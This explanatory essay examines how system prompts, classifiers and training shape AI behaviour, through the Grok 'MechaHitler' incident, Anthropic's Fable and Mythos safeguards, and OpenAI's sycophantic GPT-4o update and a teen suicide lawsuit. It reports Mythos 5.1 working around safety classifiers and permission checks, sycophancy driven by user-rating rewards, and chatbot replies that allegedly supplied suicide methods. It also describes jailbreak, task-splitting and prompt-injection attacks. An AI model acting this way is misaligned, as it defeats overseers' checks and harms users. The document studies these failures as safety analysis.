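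None of the quoted lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A person told to be blunt, human and engaging could comply in many ways, most of which wouldn't involve praising a dictator. Grok's choice among them came from its weights or from other text in its context. xAI said it came from the other text, because Grok was imitating hateful posts. This probably explains some of the replies. But the historian Angus Johnston objected that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism in a thread with no earlier bigoted posts and persisted when several users pushed back.

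Elon Musk also contradicted the claim. He wrote on July 9 that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please, which are dispositions that come from training. A few days later he said he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the model that pretraining produces. He said the next version would use more carefully selected training data. Musk's posts are informal, but he had little reason to invent a flaw in his company's main product.

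Another example is Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9. xAI reported that when users asked the model for its opinion on some subjects, it reasoned that it had none and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. xAI responded by editing the system prompt, but such an edit can suppress a behavior that the prompt did not cause.

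xAI's claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. The weights probably hadn't changed on July 8, and removing the old instructions probably stopped most of the posts. The claim doesn't hold if it means that the model contributed nothing, because a model more strongly trained against hate speech could have received the same instructions and been merely rude. After a failure like this, a company that fixes only the prompt leaves the same weights ready for the next bad edit.

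### Why the same words can affect another model differently

Models differ in how strongly training makes them follow a system prompt and in which instruction they prioritize when two conflict. Grok's instruction to match the tone of a post conflicts with any trained reluctance to repeat hatred. The model's weights determine which prevails and by how much.

They also determine what behavior an instruction produces. For example, a harmless prompt that set up a coding task was enough to produce misaligned answers from models fine-tuned partly on insecure code. Similarly, a model told to be edgy may draw on what it has learned about edgy writers, and pretraining text contains many unpleasant ones.

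How much a system prompt can improve a model's behavior depends partly on how well the model behaves without one. Among five recent Claude models, Fable 5.1 had the lowest score on single harmful requests without a prompt, 94.67%. On claude.ai, with a system prompt, it scored 99.53%, almost level with the best. Opus 5 rose from 96.34% to only 98.54%. Fable 5.1 gained more because it had more room to improve, but that doesn't explain why it overtook Opus 5. Fable 5.1, the newer model, may follow the prompt's instructions more closely, or its prompt may be better.

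Anthropic's tests of political balance come closer to using the same words on different models, since its claude.ai prompts include a standard clause on treating viewpoints evenly. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing views in 45.7% of answers on the API and 52.9% on claude.ai, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 41.4% and 60.2%. The prompt added about 7 points for Sonnet 5 and 19 for Sonnet 5.5, so a buyer who relied on the API results would have chosen the model that scored lower on this measure on claude.ai. But the rest of the two prompts may have differed, so the clause might not account for the whole gap.

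A system prompt can also make two models look more alike than they are. On the API, Opus 5.5 gave safe answers to 95.64% of risky requests about disordered eating, compared with 96.89% for Opus 5. On claude.ai, with its system prompt, the gap shrank to within the margin of error.

### How reliably prompts steer models

Researchers disagree about how dependable system prompts are. Neumann and colleagues found 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 that made claims about what system prompts can achieve. They sorted the claims by goal and recorded whether each paper said that system prompts advance or hinder it.

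The papers on alignment support both positions. Some report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers, or that stating priorities helps a model resolve conflicts between values. Others report that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions, and that prompts can introduce or amplify bias. Several found that models follow values they were trained on, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user has defined. This last finding fits the result that the prompt changed Claude's sympathy only slightly in conversations about self-harm, if the prompt had to overcome trained empathy.

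The papers also make different but compatible claims about whether prompts make models easier to control. One says that developers can "instantly govern model behaviour by editing" the text. Another says that people who write prompts are "essentially operating blind", because they can read every word and still not predict the result. An edit takes effect at once, as both Grok incidents showed, but its author may learn what the effect is only after users do. Even small changes of wording, such as "must" instead of "should", can matter.

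The review is limited as evidence about reliability because it collects claims from papers without combining their measurements into an estimate of how often prompts fail. Papers that contradict each other may have tested different models or tasks. The review also stops at 2025, and newer models may follow instructions better. Anthropic's tables fill part of this gap for one family of models. They show large gains where the instructions are specific, small gains where an instruction runs against a trained habit, and little change where the prompt doesn't cover the subject.

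Governments have begun to treat system prompts as something they can inspect. Neumann and colleagues examine a US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which name system-level instructions as a point of oversight. Prompts are attractive for this purpose because officials can read them, which they can't do with a model's weights. Neumann and colleagues warn that such oversight may create a "false sense of control", since rules about the text don't guarantee the behavior it is meant to produce.

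Publishing system prompts is still useful. Most developers of large models keep theirs secret, and outsiders could notice that the June prompt lacked a specific instruction on one of the four self-harm faults only because Anthropic publishes its prompts. But a regulator who read Grok's published prompt in early July 2025 would have found a line about well-substantiated claims and could not have predicted from it what the account posted on July 8.

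## Classifiers: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, one model with two sets of safeguards

A system prompt works only if the model follows it, while a classifier can stop a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have done. But a classifier usually covers far fewer subjects. Anthropic built Fable 5's classifiers for a few subjects, mainly hacking and biology, in which it thinks a capable model could help someone do serious damage. In Anthropic's June 2026 tests, the classifiers made no measurable difference on ordinary harmful requests or in conversations about self-harm.

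### From the first classifiers to the 2026 design

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented a defense against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safety training. It mainly addressed universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new method for each one.

The "constitution" in the name is a set of written rules about what content is acceptable. It is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's values. A language model uses the rules to generate examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, and the classifiers learn from them. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

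The first prototype withstood universal jailbreaks during thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing by about 23%. Anthropic evaluated this version's robustness on synthetic attacks, so the evidence from human testers applied to the prototype, which was impractical to use. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that the first generation reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and that someone found one universal jailbreak during a live demonstration.

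The next generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), scores the question and answer together and adds the probe that reads the main model's internal activity. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* explains how the parts combine. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and a second classifier then scores those. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the second classifier 45%, so a high probe score can outweigh a lower classifier score. For example, if the probe's score is 0.9 and the classifier's is 0.4, the final score is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4, or about 0.68.

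A large classifier that scores every exchange adds about 50% to the computing required, and screening accounts for most of the reduction to about 1%. Running that same classifier on only 5.5% of exchanges would still add 2.75%, so the second classifier must also be smaller than the one it replaced. United Nations University reports that a probe and a small classifier together outperform a larger classifier alone.

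| | First generation, later version | 2026 generation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system scores | Question and answer separately | Question and answer together, plus the model's internal activity |
| Added computing | About 23% | About 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38% | 0.05% |

A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the new system got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. An attack that got seven full answers would not count as a success.

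The probe depends on the main model's weights more than the rest of the classifier system does. It works on one model's internal activity, so it has to be trained for that model. When Anthropic wanted outsiders to attack Fable-like safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, it could reuse the second-stage classifier but had to train a new probe on the same data. A developer that retrains its main model may therefore have to retrain the probe too.

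### What separates Fable from Mythos

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (here, using Claude's answers to train a competing model). To train the cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model runs many commands, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

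Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable but with some of these safeguards lifted, so any consistent difference in behavior between the two must come from outside the weights. The pair is an unusually good natural experiment, but the name "Mythos" covers several configurations. In most of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 ran with no safeguards. The first customers, who defend important software, got it without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. Two Mythos 5 customers could therefore have different requests blocked.

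Anthropic checks who gets access to Mythos, and these checks replace some of the protection that the classifiers provide. It also keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests and for harmless requests that the classifiers flagged.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two updates. With version 5.1, released on September 1, vetted life scientists could use Mythos through a verification program, and Anthropic said it would soon add Mythos to a similar program for cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of November 9, again describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. Organizations in either field can apply for access to Mythos.

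Where Anthropic lifts a classifier, safety depends more on the model's own trained behavior, which can get worse between versions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), points out that in long conversations about biological weapons, the rate of safe responses on the API fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. With the claude.ai system prompt, it fell only from 92% to 89%. Anthropic ran the September tests without its production classifiers, which would probably catch many of these conversations in Fable. A researcher with the biology classifiers lifted might not have that protection.

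### What happens to a flagged request

The Claude apps pass a flagged request to another model, while the API blocks it by default. API developers can instead write their own code to send the request to a different model, or turn on automatic fallback, which records the switch in the response. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and the user can't turn it off.

When Fable 5 launched, its fallback model was Opus 4.8. For version 5.1, Anthropic tested two fallback models, Opus 4.8 for requests about cybersecurity and the newer Opus 5 for those about biology or AI development.

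The first version of the safeguard on AI development was hidden, and it would have been the hardest to attribute to the right layer. According to Mowshowitz's earlier post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to modify users' requests and steer the model away from helping, so a user would have seen only a strangely weak answer from Fable. Anthropic soon replaced this version with visible fallback.

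Anthropic reported at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier classifiers' 0.05% refusal rate, which is per request, because a single flagged request is enough to count a whole session. At 0.05% per request, about 1% of sessions with 20 requests would contain a refusal. Fable 5's classifiers also covered much more, since Anthropic deliberately included most of biology and chemistry.

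The 5.1 safeguards interrupt harmless work less often, partly because Anthropic changed what they should catch. They let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which the software's own developers usually have. They still don't let it look for flaws in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's method. Anthropic also found that the new classifiers blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did, though still more than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

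### How much hacking the classifiers prevent

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in building working attacks from known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each of 41 flaws, it counts the steps the model completes toward full control, up to 16. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

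The delay probably occurs because the first steps of building an exploit, such as reading code and reproducing a crash, look much like ordinary debugging. 10a Labs, a firm that tested the classifiers for Anthropic, found that they responded to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared together. An attacker might still gain something from the turns before the flag. But Anthropic reports that when it set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, the model made no progress on its cybersecurity tests. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests.

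With fallback on, the classifiers reduce the hacking help a user can get to roughly what Opus 4.8 can offer, which is why Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. On ExploitBench, that would mean a loss of about 5 steps out of 16. The actual loss could be larger, because Opus 4.8 normally runs with its own cybersecurity classifiers and Anthropic measured its score of 5.56 without them.

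Anthropic tested the safeguards against deliberate evasion by using a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 as an automated attacker. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short hacking task, and it could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

| Model under attack, with its default safeguards | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 73% |
| Opus 4.8 | 57% |
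| Fable 5 | 5% |

These models differ in both weights and classifiers, and the table has no row for Mythos 5 without classifiers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers. Still, other evidence suggests that the classifiers account for most of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A lack of capability is unlikely to explain it, because Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually complete, and Fable 5 is more capable than they are. Stronger refusal training is also unlikely to explain it, because on the API without classifiers, Fable 5's weights handled 97.09% of single harmful requests safely, slightly less than Opus 4.8's 97.46%.

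A second test, close to the reverse experiment, put Opus 4.8's weights behind classifiers very similar to Fable's. Members of the public made about 100,000 attempts to get this combination to complete hacking tasks, and only two succeeded, both on the simpler tasks. This result isn't directly comparable with the 57%, because participants had no API access for automated attacks and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Still, it suggests that the classifiers also work with other weights.

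Experts did better than the public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got Fable 5 to answer individual harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but it couldn't reliably get Fable to complete a long task. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't expect them to be unbreakable. They are useful partly because they delay attackers long enough for the company to notice and respond.

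Classifiers are also weak against harmful tasks split into harmless parts. In about 74 hours of testing, outside testers could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they did produce one by combining generic or defensive material from Fable with a less capable model's work on the decisive steps. Anthropic thinks less capable models could have produced similar results without Fable's help. A classifier that scores one conversation is unlikely to detect a purpose that exists only in the attacker's overall plan, so Anthropic would have to find such attacks in its stored traffic.

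In September, Anthropic repeated the automated attack with a revised set of tasks. According to Mowshowitz, the attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5. Over the same period, the rate at which the underlying model built a working Firefox exploit without safeguards rose from 88.4% to 98.0%. The attacker's success rate barely changed, which suggests that the classifiers limited it, although the tasks may have been too simple for the model's greater hacking skill to matter.

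While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. These cases and some related behavior made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. A classifier that screens a single answer doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but a model that can run commands may have other ways to reach the same result.

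### The safeguards-on audit of June 2026

Anthropic measures alignment mainly with an automated behavioral audit. An investigator model sets up scenarios, plays the users and tries to provoke bad behavior from the model under test. A judge model then scores the conversations on dozens of measures, such as deception and cooperation with misuse, for which lower scores are better. The company normally audits the model without its outside safeguards.

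For the June release, Anthropic added a smaller audit with the safeguards on. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 investigated Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 440 times each. It used only the scenarios designed to elicit misuse and could take at most 50 actions per investigation. All three models ran behind their production classifiers, and flagged requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8.

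Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than the other two models. However, requests fell back to Opus in over half of the conversations, so the "Fable 5" results often reflect two models. The fallback rate was far above the 5% seen in ordinary sessions because every scenario was an attempt at misuse.

Fallback doesn't obviously explain why Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 takes over a flagged request, it should answer about as safely as if the investigator had asked it directly. The advantage may have come from the requests that Fable 5 answered itself, or the switch may have interrupted conversations that were building toward harm. Auditing Mythos 5 on the same scenarios would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic compared Fable 5 only with models with different weights.

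### Why fallback can worsen an alignment score

In September, Anthropic ran an audit that compared the two configurations of version 5.1 directly, with about 720 investigations of each.

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | On | Off |
| Other classifiers | On | On |
| When a classifier fires | Another model continues | The system blocks the model from continuing |

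Anthropic found that fallback caused "minor regressions on several dimensions", including the overall score for misaligned behavior. It had seen the same effect with Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on one measure, how often it helped with forbidden hacking, because it had no cybersecurity classifiers.

Most of Mythos 5.1's classifiers were running in this test, so the comparison is mainly between two ways of responding when a classifier fires. The result is not evidence that classifiers made the model less aligned than it is on its own.

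Fallback can raise the rate of bad answers. Suppose a classifier flags 100 conversations, and the main model would have given 2 bad answers if it had answered them all. A hard block gives none, because the flagged conversations get no answer. Fallback to a slightly less careful model might give 3. The system with fallback then gives the most bad answers, even though the main model's weights are the same in all three cases.

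Even if the fallback model were as well aligned as the main one, fallback would still give 2 bad answers, more than the hard block, because a conversation that continues can still go wrong. Anthropic's explanation, that the fallback model was less aligned than Fable 5.1 and so behaved worse, covers only the rest of the effect. It fits Opus 4.8 better than Opus 5, which scored slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the main audit, so the cybersecurity fallbacks are the more likely source of the problem. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the flagged requests Mythos 5.1 would have refused without a block, so the audit can't show whether fallback was worse than having no classifier.

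A worse score also doesn't necessarily mean a model is more dangerous. Anthropic notes that when scores are this low, misuse measures mostly capture whether a model is willing to give slight help, rather than how harmful that help is. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 turned Firefox crashes into working exploits in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. Someone attacking a server would gain less from a willing Opus 4.8 than from a Mythos 5.1 that helps only occasionally.

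### Prompt injection and the fallback model

This argument for fallback works when the user is the source of the danger, but not for prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent will follow them instead of the user's. The user is then the victim, and a weaker model may be easier to hijack.

Mowshowitz found this pattern in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. In the coding tests, every successful attack hit a fallback model, usually Opus 4.8. In the browser tests, 21 of the 29 successful attacks hit a fallback model, and 20 of those hit Opus 4.8. Most of the successful attacks in these tests therefore happened after a safeguard had replaced the model the user had chosen. We can't tell from these counts how much more vulnerable Opus 4.8 is, because we would also need to know how often it was in control.

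The classifiers, which exist to protect others from a malicious user, can therefore leave an innocent user less protected. For example, a user might ask an agent to read reports about software flaws and update a company's servers. If the subject triggers the cybersecurity classifier, Opus 4.8 takes over with access to the same files and tools, and it may be more likely to follow an instruction hidden in one of the reports.

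### The case for fallback

Anthropic's main argument for fallback is that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. Most people whose requests trigger the biology classifier are presumably students, doctors or researchers, and a capable older model can answer most of their questions.

Fallback also makes stricter classifiers practical. Few people would accept a product that refused most biology questions, but with fallback, a false alarm only lowered the quality of the answer. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to catch far more than necessary, release Fable 5 sooner, and narrow the classifiers later. It acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model as soon as it safely could. The danger is that a company might leave such safeguards in place because users complain less about them. Anthropic did narrow the cybersecurity classifiers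 when it released Fable 5.1, less than three months after Fable 5.

Fallback has other drawbacks. For example, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how it produces benchmark scores that partly measure the wrong model. But a hard block would also prevent testers from measuring Fable on the questions that trigger fallback.

The strongest disagreement is over which model should take over. Mowshowitz argues that users should be able to turn fallback off and let the task fail, or at least fall back to Opus 5, which is more resistant to prompt injection. He sometimes switches to Opus 5 when he expects a classifier to fire. Anthropic already falls back to Opus 5 for biology, but it would be a riskier fallback for cybersecurity. Without safeguards, Opus 5 built working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts, about six times the rate of Opus 4.8. Its classifiers would block some harmful requests,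 but they trigger less readily than Fable's.

The other proposal, letting the task fail, seems better for agents. It is already the default on the API, and Anthropic could easily offer it in the apps. A student with a question about enzymes is better off with an answer from an older model, but someone whose agent can read private email and send messages may prefer that it stop, since a failed task is usually easier to fix than a hijacked one.

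## ChatGPT in 2025: a flattering update and conversations with users in distress

A classifier for hacking or biology won't detect a chatbot that agrees with its users too much. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Four months later, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI has explained in some detail which layers caused the flattery. It has said much less about the death, but on the day of the lawsuit it described weaknesses in two of ChatGPT's layers.

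### The reward signals behind the April update

OpenAI regularly fine-tunes the model behind ChatGPT to adjust its personality and usefulness. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small changes separately, then combines them in one updated model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine what the model learns.

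For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have 10%, the honest answer scores 0.76 overall and the flattering one 0.63. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training will make flattery more likely.

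In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed only an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, published on May 2, adds that the update included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination, a kind of fault that testing changes one at a time can miss.

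### Why the tests and user trials missed it

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company then gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users seemed to like the new one. But the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was biased toward models that had learned to please people, much as the new reward signal was.

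The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the test results are good.

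### A new system prompt, then the old weights

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company edited the system prompt. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

People first blamed the system prompt. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which someone had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one had instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one had instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an antidote. Willison first presented the old wording as the cause, but corrected this after OpenAI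 confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe wasn't to blame. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

| Weights | System prompt | Reported behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Probably the old wording | No comparable problem |
| April update | Old wording | Much too flattering |
| April update | New wording | OpenAI expected the edit to reduce much of the harm |
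| Previous version restored | Not stated | More balanced |

If the observers were right about the prompt's old wording, the flattery appeared when the weights changed but the prompt did not. OpenAI says the flattery ended when it restored the old weights. Together with what OpenAI disclosed about the reward signals, this is good evidence that fine-tuning was the main cause. The Sunday edit to the prompt is much weaker evidence about the cause because, as with Grok, a new prompt can suppress a behavior that the old one did not cause.

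The old prompt may still have contributed, since the same words can affect two sets of weights differently. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to measure how often the model flattered users under all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new prompts, and it published no such measurements. The rollback also reversed every change in the update at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Measuring that would take another training run with only that signal removed.

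### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI acknowledged in its May account that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less often a year earlier. Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26.

The April update can't have played a part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after Adam died. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC prepared in October, nevertheless quotes OpenAI's admission about that update as evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic. Earlier versions may also have been too agreeable, and OpenAI says it had discussed the risk for a while, but the quoted admission is about the April update.

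The complaint alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by December. The model often replied with sympathy and sometimes suggested help. According to the complaint, it also gave him detailed information about suicide methods, even after he reported attempts, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and offered to help him write a note. In one exchange it resisted at first and gave crisis resources, then answered when he gave a different reason for asking. In the last conversation, the family alleges, it recognized his intent and still answered practical questions.

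### What the monitoring system reportedly flagged

The family's lawyers say that OpenAI's moderation system, a set of classifiers that score text and images, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. A photograph of his preparations that he uploaded on the last night scored 0%. The lawyers allege that the system never stopped a conversation.

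The complaint doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained these scores. According to Tech Policy Press, most of the figures were already in the original complaint, which the family filed before OpenAI would normally have had to hand over internal records. The lawyers may therefore have run his messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool. If so, the scores would show what the classifiers could detect, but not necessarily what OpenAI's system recorded at the time.

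If the scores are right, two things went wrong. The classifier missed the danger in the photograph, perhaps because it scored the image without the months of conversation before it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that content sometimes got through because a classifier underestimated its severity, and says the company was adjusting the thresholds. But a lower threshold would make no difference to the 23 messages that had already scored above 90%. The product also needed a rule for responding to messages with such high scores.

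OpenAI's post describes few such rules for self-harm. Classifiers blocked answers that violated the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors. Human reviewers examined conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. The post does not mention human review of those cases.

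Someone who writes about suicidal thoughts should set off a self-harm classifier, but a supportive answer may be the right response, so a high score on a user's message doesn't mean that the system should have blocked the reply. The flags could, however, have been used to send the conversation to a stricter model or a human reviewer. The lawsuit asks for more. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the family wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, and wants mandatory age verification and parental consent for minors.

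The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have intervened, pointing out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics. They attribute these refusals to the moderation technology, but the one they quote reads like something the model learned in fine-tuning, and they then cite OpenAI's description of that training. This weakens the technical comparison, but their broader argument, that OpenAI made ChatGPT firmer about copyright than about suicide, doesn't depend on which layer produced the refusal.

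### The dispute over the Model Spec

The amended complaint puts more of the blame on OpenAI's written policy. According to *News Alert (2025)*, a summary of the amendment, the complaint now alleges intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference.

The lawyers say OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse all discussion of suicide. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Under it, the model was supposed to give users in distress space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. The lawyers claim Adam's use of ChatGPT then rose sharply because OpenAI had reprogrammed ChatGPT.

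That claim treats the document like a system prompt. OpenAI has said that it uses training to teach models the principles in the Model Spec, so a new version would affect users only after the company released a model trained on it. The complaint gives the publication dates but doesn't show which version was used to train the model Adam was using.

The lawyers also read the old rule broadly. The 2022 guidelines, as the complaint reproduces them, require refusal of content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which doesn't obviously cover a person describing their own despair. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy, which also conflicts with the claim that ChatGPT refused the whole subject until May 2024. The February 2025 version still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm,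 so the model violated that policy too if the conversations happened as the family alleges.

The instruction to stay in the conversation may still have made matters worse. A model trained to keep talking about suicide but never help with it must judge each message correctly, possibly hundreds of times a day. A model that always refuses to discuss suicide needs less judgment, but it would also turn away people who want to talk.

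### Safety training in long conversations

On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its training.

The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation while the text it reads grows. After thousands of words in which the assistant has written as an intimate and agreeable friend, another reply in the same style becomes more likely. If most of the safety training used short conversations, it may not overcome the influence of all that text. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI didn't give a cause.

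The lawyers cite two of GPT-4o's scores as evidence that OpenAI's tests had hidden the weakness. They say the model scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The lower score may not be due to length alone. OpenAI builds its newer tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the conversations were probably also harder.

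The family rejects long conversations as the main explanation. Their lawyers say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, and they accuse OpenAI of using the issue to distract from its policy changes. If they are right about the first exchanges, the model had a weakness that better performance in long conversations wouldn't fix.

In its court response on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

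Both accounts of ChatGPT's behavior could be true, because a model can recommend a crisis line 100 times and also answer dangerous questions. Counting the recommendations doesn't show how often it refused when it should have. Complete logs could show that, but they wouldn't establish whether its answers caused the death.

### Retraining the default model

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model, by then GPT-5, with a version it had fine-tuned to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians had helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August 15. These are the shares of answers that did not violate OpenAI's policies:

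| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

This is the clearest evidence about a single layer in OpenAI's response, because it compares two sets of weights on the same tests. On the self-harm tests, the new model gave a little over half as many bad answers as the old one. It still failed on 11% of the requests for instructions, though OpenAI chose difficult cases and warns that these rates don't represent ordinary use. The retraining may have made the model slightly worse at factual questions, as its accuracy on one test of them fell from 46% to 44%.

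The two largest gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built those tests around conversations in which its existing models did badly, so the August score was bound to be low. Almost any different model would have done better in some of those conversations. Language models also graded the answers.

Clinicians found smaller gains. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that they judged the new model to give 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance, and 39% fewer in those about other mental health emergencies. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so they sometimes differed on what counts as a good answer.

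OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers about self-harm had fallen by 65% in actual use. This figure is more relevant to users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining, because OpenAI attributes the drop to both the improved model and "additional safeguards". Small changes in the rate affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people.

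### Routing sensitive conversations to another model

One additional safeguard was routing some conversations to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans to use its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for sensitive moments. By late October, it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer. Claude's fallback also switches models mid-conversation, but it sends hacking requests to a less capable model to limit what a user can do.

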